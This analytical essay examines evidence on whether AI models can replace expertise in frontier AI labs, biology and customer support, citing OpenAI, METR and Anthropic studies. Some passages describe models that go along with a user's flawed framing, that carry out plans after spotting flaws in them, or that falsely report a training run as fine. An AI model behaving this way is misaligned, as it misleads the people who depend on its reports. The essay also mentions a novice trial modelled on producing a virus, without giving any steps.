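The public records give this view only mixed support. *BLOOM* (2024) notes that hundreds of researchers collaborated on the model, but Hugging Face assigned just over half a dozen full-time employees to work out and run the training. Their coordination problems were often mundane. For example, the supercomputer's scheduler let only the person who had started a job stop it, so the team built a workaround for when that person was away. The team also had members in Europe and on Canada's west coast, so nobody had to carry a pager overnight.

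However, pretraining a small open model probably needs the least organisation of any part of the work. A frontier lab also has to combine the results of many teams working on data, post-training and products, and these records contain little about that.

Like Hymans's theory of nuclear programmes, Lambert's argument is hard to test, because Meta also had a great deal of money and computing power, which would have helped under almost any structure. Google is a better test. Many observers, including Lambert for a time, thought its AI effort was finished after Jeff Dean, Noam Shazeer and other important employees left, but it stayed competitive. Lambert suspects that the predictions of failure helped by giving the remaining staff something to prove. The simpler explanation is that much of what the departing researchers knew was also in Google's code, records and remaining teams, and that a follower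 lab that hired one of them would get only what that person knew.

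## How much of the work inside AI labs can models now do?

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic can give an AI model access to their company's own code, logs and old experiments, which a rival doesn't get by hiring away one researcher. In the autumn of 2026, both companies released figures on what the models do with this access, or let outsiders release some. The models do a lot of the labs' work, but so far mostly tasks that people have already chosen and described.

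### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

The newest figures on individual tasks come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, which estimates how often the company's coding agents finished a researcher's task without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

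The kind of task matters a lot too. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model. This is a bit surprising, since these models are best known for writing code. One possible reason is that serving code has to be very fast and work with a lot of other software, while an agent monitoring a run can often read the logs and correctly report that nothing is wrong.

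The monitoring result matters more here, because spotting faults early is one of the skills newcomers to large training runs lack. But if most days of a run are uneventful, an agent could have a high success rate and still miss the rare fault that ruins the model. An average over everyday monitoring jobs doesn't measure how often an agent would catch a bug like the worst one in the SmolLM3 run, which didn't show up in the logs.

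A September post from OpenAI, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how the company had measured success up to July. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and the analysis left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. If they keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail, the success rate describes only the easier part of their work. But people tend to give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, so the rise since March may understate the progress.

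In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of a day or less because the system works under human direction. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention, so the system still relies heavily on supervision.

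The most interesting evidence in the September post is mostly anecdotal. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knows, they didn't ask other people instead.

Those office hours served the same purpose as the visits and phone calls between laser laboratories. Their decline suggests that a model can supply a lot of relational knowledge when it has access to a source of it, as OpenAI's agents did in OpenAI's systems. A follower lab could let an agent search its own systems, but the agent would find only what that lab had already learned.

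This work takes a lot of computing. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every working day of human labour. The median researcher was then using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's list prices, and $2,400 a day in November. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. At $2,400 a day, a follower lab paying list prices would spend about $600,000 a year on each researcher.

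### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

A lab can finish more tasks without making better models any sooner. OpenAI warns that the work agents can't do will take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and that compute also limits progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic.

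Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR made this estimate. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to late October. They interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

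METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Its public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, that number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

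That interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it doesn't account for different ways of doing the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. METR says the lower figure could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

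METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. The 80% estimate is much less certain than the acceleration itself, because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done without AI.

Even so, there is some reason to take the main finding seriously, because people are a little more credible when they find more than they expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows the labs closely, notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

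METR judged that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions might come soon. If METR is right about both this limit and the speedup, Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while its people were still doing or directing the most important work.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public, describing the speed-up from AI in an August report as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators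 implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

The factor of two got so much attention because Anthropic has committed to treating a dramatic acceleration of research as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration". In November, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) objected strongly to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

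They may well be right, but a threshold for a lab's overall pace doesn't measure whether models can replace experts. A lab could double its pace with tools that help only people who already know how to train a model.

Readers also have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, and Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks a rival could use this information just by reading it, which would make it secret rather than tacit. But companies also redact out of habit, so the redactions are only weak evidence about where Anthropic's advantage lies.

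### Seventy times faster on a small task

Developers also test models on research tasks before releasing them. Anthropic publishes the results in a system card, a document about a new model's abilities and risks. Its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model from June 2026, includes a task where the model must speed up code that trains a small language model. On average, Mythos 5 made the code run 69.61 times faster. In earlier cards, Anthropic had treated a fourfold speed-up as equivalent to four to eight hours of a skilled person's work.

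Such tests were useful for showing that a model couldn't take over a researcher's job, since that would require it to do at least the tasks that take a researcher a day. But a model that does such a task easily might be able to take over the job, or might just be very good at this sort of task. Once models pass all the tests, Anthropic can't tell from the results which is true, and has to rely on other evidence, including its own staff's experience of working with the model.

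Later models have made this problem worse. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, the September model, on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. It based its view of the improvement mainly on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun test and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

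The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which volunteers have competed since 2024 to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible on eight chips. They have cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. The contest publishes each record along with the change that produced it, so outsiders can see how fast people were cutting the time before AI agents joined in, which isn't possible with most tests of AI models.

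In April 2026, METR classified which contributions to the speedrun came from humans and which from agents, in a study listed in its *Notes*. This is a good way to watch AI research in the open, but it can understate the agents' share, because a volunteer can get an idea from a chatbot and submit it under their own name. The pace of new records also depends on how many people are competing.

Even a huge speed-up on a task like this is weak evidence about a training run that lasts for months, partly because the size of the speed-up depends on how slow the code was to begin with. Nobody will make a frontier lab's main training software 70 times faster, because its engineers have already removed most of the waste.

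Feedback also comes much faster in the contest than in a lab. An agent working on a three-minute run can try nearly 500 ideas a day, and a bad idea wastes three minutes. A lab whose runs take three months gets four tries a year if it runs them back to back, and a bad idea can cost millions of dollars. The contest also sets a target in advance, so everyone knows when they have reached it. And a run on eight chips can't produce the faults that appear only with many more chips.

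Labs seem to spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, so a model that makes small experiments faster helps with a large part of what they do. Somebody still has to work out which results will hold up in the large run.

### Execution and judgement

Anthropic also reviewed 886 everyday uses of the June model and found failures, despite the model's very high score on the training task. The company concluded that the model was speeding up engineering execution more than research judgement. Execution means doing work that someone has already specified, such as writing the code for an experiment and fixing it when it crashes. Judgement means choosing the experiment, interpreting the result, and deciding when to stop.

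Models have improved since June, but this gap doesn't seem to have closed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the September model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". The card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, mentions "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in a biology exercise.

OpenAI's September post gives similar evidence, sorting its agents' output into six phases of research. The scheme comes from Epoch AI and runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output, and OpenAI says people still set its priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. However, the amount of text is a poor measure of judgement, because a plan can fit in a paragraph while the code to carry it out runs to thousands of lines. A lab staffed only by humans would probably show much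 the same pattern.

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* in July that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

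A simple model shows how an eightfold increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in a researcher's output. Suppose output is Cᵃ × E¹⁻ᵃ, where C is the amount of code, E is everything else the researcher does, and a is the weight of coding in the work. If C grows eightfold and E stays the same, output grows by a factor of 8ᵃ, which is 2 when a is one third and about 2.8 when a is one half.

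But this formula lets extra code make up for a shortage of everything else. Suppose instead that judgement takes up a fifth of a researcher's time, that models can't help with it, and that every project needs its share. Then even instant execution would make the researcher at most five times as fast, because that fifth would remain. The truth is probably somewhere between these two assumptions. Under both, a follower lab that buys execution still has to supply the judgement itself, and if its judgement is poor, it will use that execution on bad ideas.

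The extra code can also be of lower quality. In March 2026, METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks. Those agents are now out of date, but the finding is still a reason to be cautious about any success rate based on automatic scoring, because the maintainers cared about things the tests didn't check.

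### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People often misjudge how much AI helps them, so asking them is the easiest way to measure its effect but not a reliable one. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still thought it had, by about 20%.

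The 19% figure is too old to be evidence about current models. METR started another trial later in 2025 and discussed the new data in a February progress report (METR, 2026). This time, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, while newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

They were also probably too low, because METR's trial left out some of the developers and tasks that AI would presumably have helped most. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Others joined but held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. This problem gets worse as the tools improve, since fewer people will agree to work without them.

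Surveys avoid that problem but bring back the first one. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) argued that the report's staff survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk. Its objections included the sample size, the question wording and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Unlike lines of code and benchmark scores, survey answers also depend on how productive people feel.

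### Everyone in these studies was already an expert

None of the studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and METR measures what an agent could do without experts. OpenAI's figures come from its research organisation, Anthropic's come from its own engineers and models, and METR's trials mostly involved developers working on software they knew well. When an OpenAI agent completes a task "unaided", somebody in the organisation has already decided that the task was worth doing and explained what was wanted. The agent works with code that experienced engineers wrote, and the researcher can ask a colleague if the results look odd.

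The labs also have better tools than their customers. METR's estimate for Anthropic includes unreleased models. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says AI companies can devote something like 10,000 times as much compute to running their own models as outsiders use. That figure is very rough, but a follower lab clearly can't buy the same help with a subscription. Anthropic even limited how much Fable 5 would help customers build frontier models.

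It's unclear which way all this biases the results. The developers in METR's first trial may have gained so little because they knew their projects too well to need advice. A less experienced team might gain more from the same model.

But an inexperienced team is also worse at noticing when the model has gone wrong. In October, OpenAI's agents failed to finish about two thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. An expert can often tell which results to keep and which to send back. A newcomer can tell when the code crashes, but not when an agent wrongly reports that a training run looks fine.

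## Can an AI model bring a less experienced team up to expert level?

The most direct evidence on whether a model can replace expertise comes from studies of people who lacked it, mostly in customer support and biology. The customer-support results are the most encouraging, even though the model tested looks primitive today.

### Newer workers gained the most

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong. The company gave some of these workers an AI assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant used a GPT model of that period to suggest replies based on each chat, and it linked to relevant technical documents. Workers could ignore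 the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. The gain was also largest for people in their first month and zero for those with more than a year in the job.

The best workers' chats even got slightly worse, with fewer problems resolved and less satisfied customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distracted them, or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which covers a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also reports signs that AI can disrupt top performers' work. METR's first developer trial, where AI slowed down people who knew their projects well, fits this pattern.

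Whether the newcomers reached expert level depends on the group. The gain for the least skilled fifth implies a rise from about 1.4 to 1.9 problems an hour, slightly below the average worker's rate before getting the assistant. New recruits did much better. Those who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that workers who never had it took eight to ten months to reach. After five months, the recruits with the assistant were resolving more than three an hour.

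Some of that lead may reflect who got the assistant, because the company mostly didn't assign it at random. Managers chose when each person started, and the workers they chose were already better than those who never got it. Adjusting for differences between individual workers and their experience reduced the estimated average gain from 24% to 15%. But a small randomised pilot, in which 22 workers got the assistant, gave similar results. The assistant almost certainly helped, though it's less clear how far the recruits really overtook experienced colleagues.

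### Did the assistant pass on the best workers' habits?

The assistant's developer trained it on the software firm's past chats, labelling each with its outcome and flagging those by top performers. The model could therefore learn habits that good workers may not be able to list, such as asking more questions before settling on a diagnosis.

Some workers seem to have learned something from the assistant that they could use without it. When it crashed, workers who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Workers who had mostly ignored its suggestions showed no such gain. The outages were rare, though, and the estimates are noisy.

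Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured how similar the text of low-skilled workers' chats was to that of high-skilled workers' chats. Among workers with the assistant, the similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers call this only suggestive, since workers' language also changes when customers bring different problems.

This is decent evidence that a model can collect relational knowledge from records of experts at work and pass it to beginners. But the software firm owned those records, and they covered the same job the beginners were doing. The closest equivalent in AI development would be a tool built by a leading lab for its own new staff.

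The firm also had many examples, about 3 million chats in the study's data. Even so, the assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems (14%) and less on the rarest ones (11%), perhaps because its training data included too few of those. A fault that appears for the first time in a run on tens of thousands of chips is far rarer than anything in that data.

### Generalists against specialists, on paper

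Many people can answer software questions, but a lab may struggle to find someone who has run a large training job. Anthropic tested something closer to the second situation in June 2026, as part of its checks on Claude Mythos 5.

One of the company's thresholds for dangerous biology and chemistry essentially defines what it means for a model to replace an expert. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do what "would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Part of the testing used a beneficial task, planning how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease.

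Each of the six teams had two people, a biologist with a doctorate and someone skilled at using language models. Each team had 16 hours and access to Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts then graded the plans.

Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI. Anthropic thinks this suggests the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

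Six teams are too few to show that the generalists were better. If the specialists had no advantage and luck decided the ranking, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The result is still evidence against the specialists having a big advantage. Every team had the model, so nobody knows how the specialists would have compared with the generalists without it. The specialists might have won easily, in which case the model closed a real gap, or the task might not have needed much specialist knowledge.

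The generalists also had doctorates in a related field, so they weren't beginners, and they had a partner whose only job was to get good work out of the model. Nobody tested the plans physically, so graders could only judge whether they looked sound. A language model should be especially good at producing a document that looks sound to an expert.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed the threshold, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In Anthropic's other biology tests, experts found that the model tended to accept whatever framing the user gave it and sometimes carried out plans even after spotting flaws in them. Its performance dropped quickly when users steered it badly.

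The company was more definite about its own field, AI research. After extensive internal use, it wrote that Mythos 5 "does not seem close to being able to substitute" for its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. In the exercise described in the same document, a model helped generalists match specialists on a two-day plan. Later models are better at AI research, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that a model that helps this much in a short exercise can replace experts in their daily work.

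### Novices in a real laboratory

Two studies of biology novices, both using models from around mid-2025, show how much the type of task matters.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve at a computer. With AI models, novices were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

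Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of the researchers worked at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks without instruction. The tasks were modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers had the models' safety filters switched off, so blocked requests probably don't explain the results.

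Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But about 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6. The trial was too small to give a more precise estimate, mainly because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An enormous effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still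 quite possible.

In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers wrote that the result surprised most experts and professional forecasters. In a survey before the trial, both groups had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The organiser also warned that a trial like this may understate what AI can do in the real world, because many participants were slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. This is a reasonable concern, but participants who used the models more or uploaded more images were no better at growing cells.

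The models used in the trial are also old by now. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and many more have come out since. A repeat with current models might well find a larger effect.

### Why the written and physical results differ

The obvious explanation is that laboratory work is manual. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) predicted that AI assistants would help little with physical skills, such as handling a pipette, and more with undocumented tricks and knowledge scattered across fields. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits this explanation because a movement is easier to copy after watching someone do it.

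But some details of the trial complicate this. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, which is very hands-on. They were much less useful for assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty was in choosing the right pieces and materials, which people can largely do at a screen. The models often chose wrongly. Novices with AI made their first requests for materials sooner than the others did, but were about equally likely to request the right ones.

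A lack of dexterity can't explain that. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices couldn't recognise a wrong answer or tell what to ask next. An expert writes a test question in the correct terms and includes the facts that matter. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice those facts, describe them, judge the answer and act on it, over and over for weeks.

The trial also required people to finish several difficult tasks, while a written test gives credit for each answer. If one task stops nearly everyone, help with the others hardly changes how many people finish them all. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes the related point that access to knowledge is only one link in the chain for biological risk in general.

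AI development doesn't involve wet-lab work, but it does produce many wrong answers that look right. If the novices failed mainly because they couldn't catch the models' mistakes, an inexperienced AI team could fail for the same reason.

### Is tacit knowledge overrated?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, meaning skills nobody can put into words. They think the assumption that a weapon requires such skills creates a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training, and to past efforts to document how scientists construct pathogens. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and concluded that the models could accurately guide a user through producing a live virus.

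They have a point, and the laboratory trial partly supports it. The organisers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. More than half of the novices without AI managed it anyway, using the internet. Nine people across the two groups finished all the core tasks with no teacher at all. Anyone worried about weapons has to care about those nine, since a few successes among many attempts could be enough. (A follower lab with money for one big run cares more about the typical result.)

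However, Brent and McKelvey's evidence mostly shows that people can succeed without a teacher, not that they can succeed without tacit knowledge. People acquire most tacit knowledge through practice, which they can do alone. A famous success also doesn't show how many people tried and gave up. AI models can give accurate guidance on a screen, as they did for novices in the written study, but most novices who used newer models in a laboratory failed. The Soviet biological weapons programme had trained scientists and detailed documents, but it still had to move experienced staff when it moved the work.

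Kemp's centrifuge engineers developed their skill through practice, which suggests a way to reconcile these views. A model may be useful mainly because it shortens the practice people need. The result for growing cells fits this well, since many people in both groups learned to grow them, and those with AI learned sooner.

### From the laboratory to the training run

Some features of AI development should make it easier for an AI model to substitute for expertise there than in a biology laboratory, but substitution looks much harder for one kind of training run. The entries for training runs below are rough and come from reasoning about how the work differs, not from a study that compared the two.

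| | Customer support | Laboratory biology | Small training run | Full-size training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwork | None | A lot | None | Little, outside the data centre |
| What the model can see | The whole chat | What people describe or photograph | Code, settings and logs | Code, settings and logs |
| How soon a mistake shows | Usually within the hour | Often days or weeks | Minutes to days | Sometimes weeks |
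| Cost of another try | Very low | Materials and days of work | Low | Possibly millions of dollars |

The second row may matter as much as the first. An AI agent working on a training run doesn't depend on a novice to describe what happened or to ask the right question before it runs a small test. That avoids much of what went wrong for the biology novices.

A follower lab's staff would also start ahead of those novices. They would probably be good software engineers who had never trained a very large model, so they would be more like the generalists in Anthropic's exercise. A current model could probably bring such a team close to expert results on small runs, where the team could check its advice quickly and cheaply.

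Full-size runs are different because small errors in judgement add up. Suppose a run depends on 20 decisions, and one undetected mistake would spoil it. A team that gets each decision right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right. At 99%, the chance is 82%. So a model that made an inexperienced team slightly better at each decision could more than double the team's chance of success. But a team that looks nearly as good as the experts on each decision could still fail far more often over the whole run.

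In real runs, teams can recover from mistakes more easily than this suggests, since they can go back to a checkpoint or start again. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, which may require records of earlier models, as it did with SmolLM3.

The remaining gap is the kind of judgement that Collins calls collective. Customer-support workers had clear measures of success, and the biology trial had fixed pass marks. A lab has neither when it decides whether a slightly disappointing model is worth another month of computing. An AI assistant's tendency to accept the user's framing would be a handicap here, because a team that asks how to continue a doomed run needs to be told to stop. An experienced colleague may be more likely to say so.

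Letting the agent do more of the work might avoid some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues found that novices often held the models back, so an inexperienced lab might get better results by interfering less. The risk is that the lab would then rely on the agent both to do the work and to report honestly on how it went.

### What a direct test would look like

None of these studies asked people to train an AI model. A direct test would take teams of engineers who had never managed a large training run and give them all the same chips, budget and goal. The researchers would randomly assign each team an AI model, an experienced colleague or neither, then compare what the teams produced.

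Researchers would need to compare less experienced people with AI, less experienced people without it, and experts to tell whether AI can replace expertise or only improves performance. The laboratory trial had no expert group, and the tabletop exercise had no group without AI.

A small trial of this kind should be feasible. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and according to METR's post, finding skilled people to run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. Scoring would probably be easier than in biology, since researchers can test the trained models automatically. They could also plant a few hard-to-notice faults in the software and measure how many each team finds and how long it takes.

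The results would go out of date quickly and apply only to runs of about the size the researchers could afford. No one will give a team of beginners a frontier-scale data centre for three months to serve as a control group, so the best available evidence on the largest runs comes from less experienced companies that tried them with their own money.

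## Do the labs that caught up show that expertise is a barrier?

Since 2023, several companies that had never built a frontier model have come within months of the leaders. They provide a rough natural experiment on whether unwritten skill is a serious barrier. If it is, companies with money and clever engineers but few veterans should have stalled, or at least taken much longer than companies that could hire veterans. The experiment is rough because the companies also differed in chips, funding and goals.

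### How far behind are the followers?

A common way to measure the gap is to find when a leading model first matched a follower's best model. Edwards and Emberson (2026) did this in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, the kind of combined score that METR used at Anthropic. They found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate from the previous October of three months.

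The same data can make the gap look bigger. The average difference was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Comparing countries also gives a longer lag. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

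Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in October, is one of the strongest open-weight models in late 2026. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the model took 93 days to match an American closed model on one index. On another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it scored 46 to 47, about a fifth below the leaders.

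It's hard to say whether the gap is shrinking. The blogger yaroslavvb used Artificial Analysis scores in *How far behind is open-source AI?* to calculate that it peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had narrowed to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, only a month after the peak in yaroslavvb's analysis. The measured lag drops whenever a strong follower model comes out, then grows until the next one, so the trend depends heavily on the starting date and the tests.

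Followers also lag further on private tests, whose questions developers can't train on. The same 17-benchmark analysis found a lag of 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones. By contrast, *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found a gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17% in 2023. Arena ranks models by people's votes on which of two answers is better, so a small gap there may only mean that both models handle ordinary requests well.

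How Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, compares with the best American models depends heavily on the test. When Moonshot released it in July 2026, it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding on Arena, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described an industry in shock. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the best American models. On a 32-step simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached between 28 and 29.

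Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the overall lag. But as *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* puts it, "the months are denser now". If Anthropic really is improving its models twice as fast as before, a follower that stays six months behind is falling further behind in capability.

### Four companies that got close

The table uses Epoch AI's scores from spring 2026, when Edwards and Emberson published their data. Differences of a point or two mean little, because the margins of error are several points wide.

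| Company | Start | Model | Score | Leading model with a similar score | Training compute compared with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 147.4 | o3, April 2025 (147.3) | About 7.6 times as much |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 (147.3) | About a sixteenth |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | About an eleventh |
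| Meta's rebuilt team | Mid-2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (155.3) | No estimate |

xAI had nearly everything. Elon Musk could raise billions of dollars, the founding team came largely from places like Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the company quickly built one of the largest AI data centres in the world. It took about two years to draw roughly level with the leaders.

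DeepSeek and Moonshot had far fewer chips. DeepSeek, backed by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 in January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho (2026) estimates that R1 used about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though the o1 figure is a rough guess. Moonshot took about three years to go from nothing to Kimi K3.

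By these estimates, Grok 4 used more than 80 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored about the same. The comparison favors Moonshot because Kimi came out six months later, when better methods were public. Epoch AI also labels its estimate for Grok 4 speculative. Still, a company with few chips and a fairly young staff roughly matched Grok 4 soon after its release, which makes it hard to believe that only veterans can build frontier models.

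Meta is the best evidence that expertise is a barrier. It fell behind despite having money, a huge number of chips and a team that had already trained Llama 3. In mid-2025 it set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired researchers from its rivals, reportedly offering some of them $100 million or more. About nine months later it released Muse Spark, which was roughly two months behind the leaders on Epoch AI's index.

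So the new people may have brought something that Meta couldn't get from its chips. But Meta also broke up the old Llama group, a change Lambert credits for the recovery, and it kept buying chips. The old team already had experience of large training runs. If Meta needed expertise, it probably needed judgement about what to build, or an organisation that could act on that judgement, more than the ability to keep a big run going.

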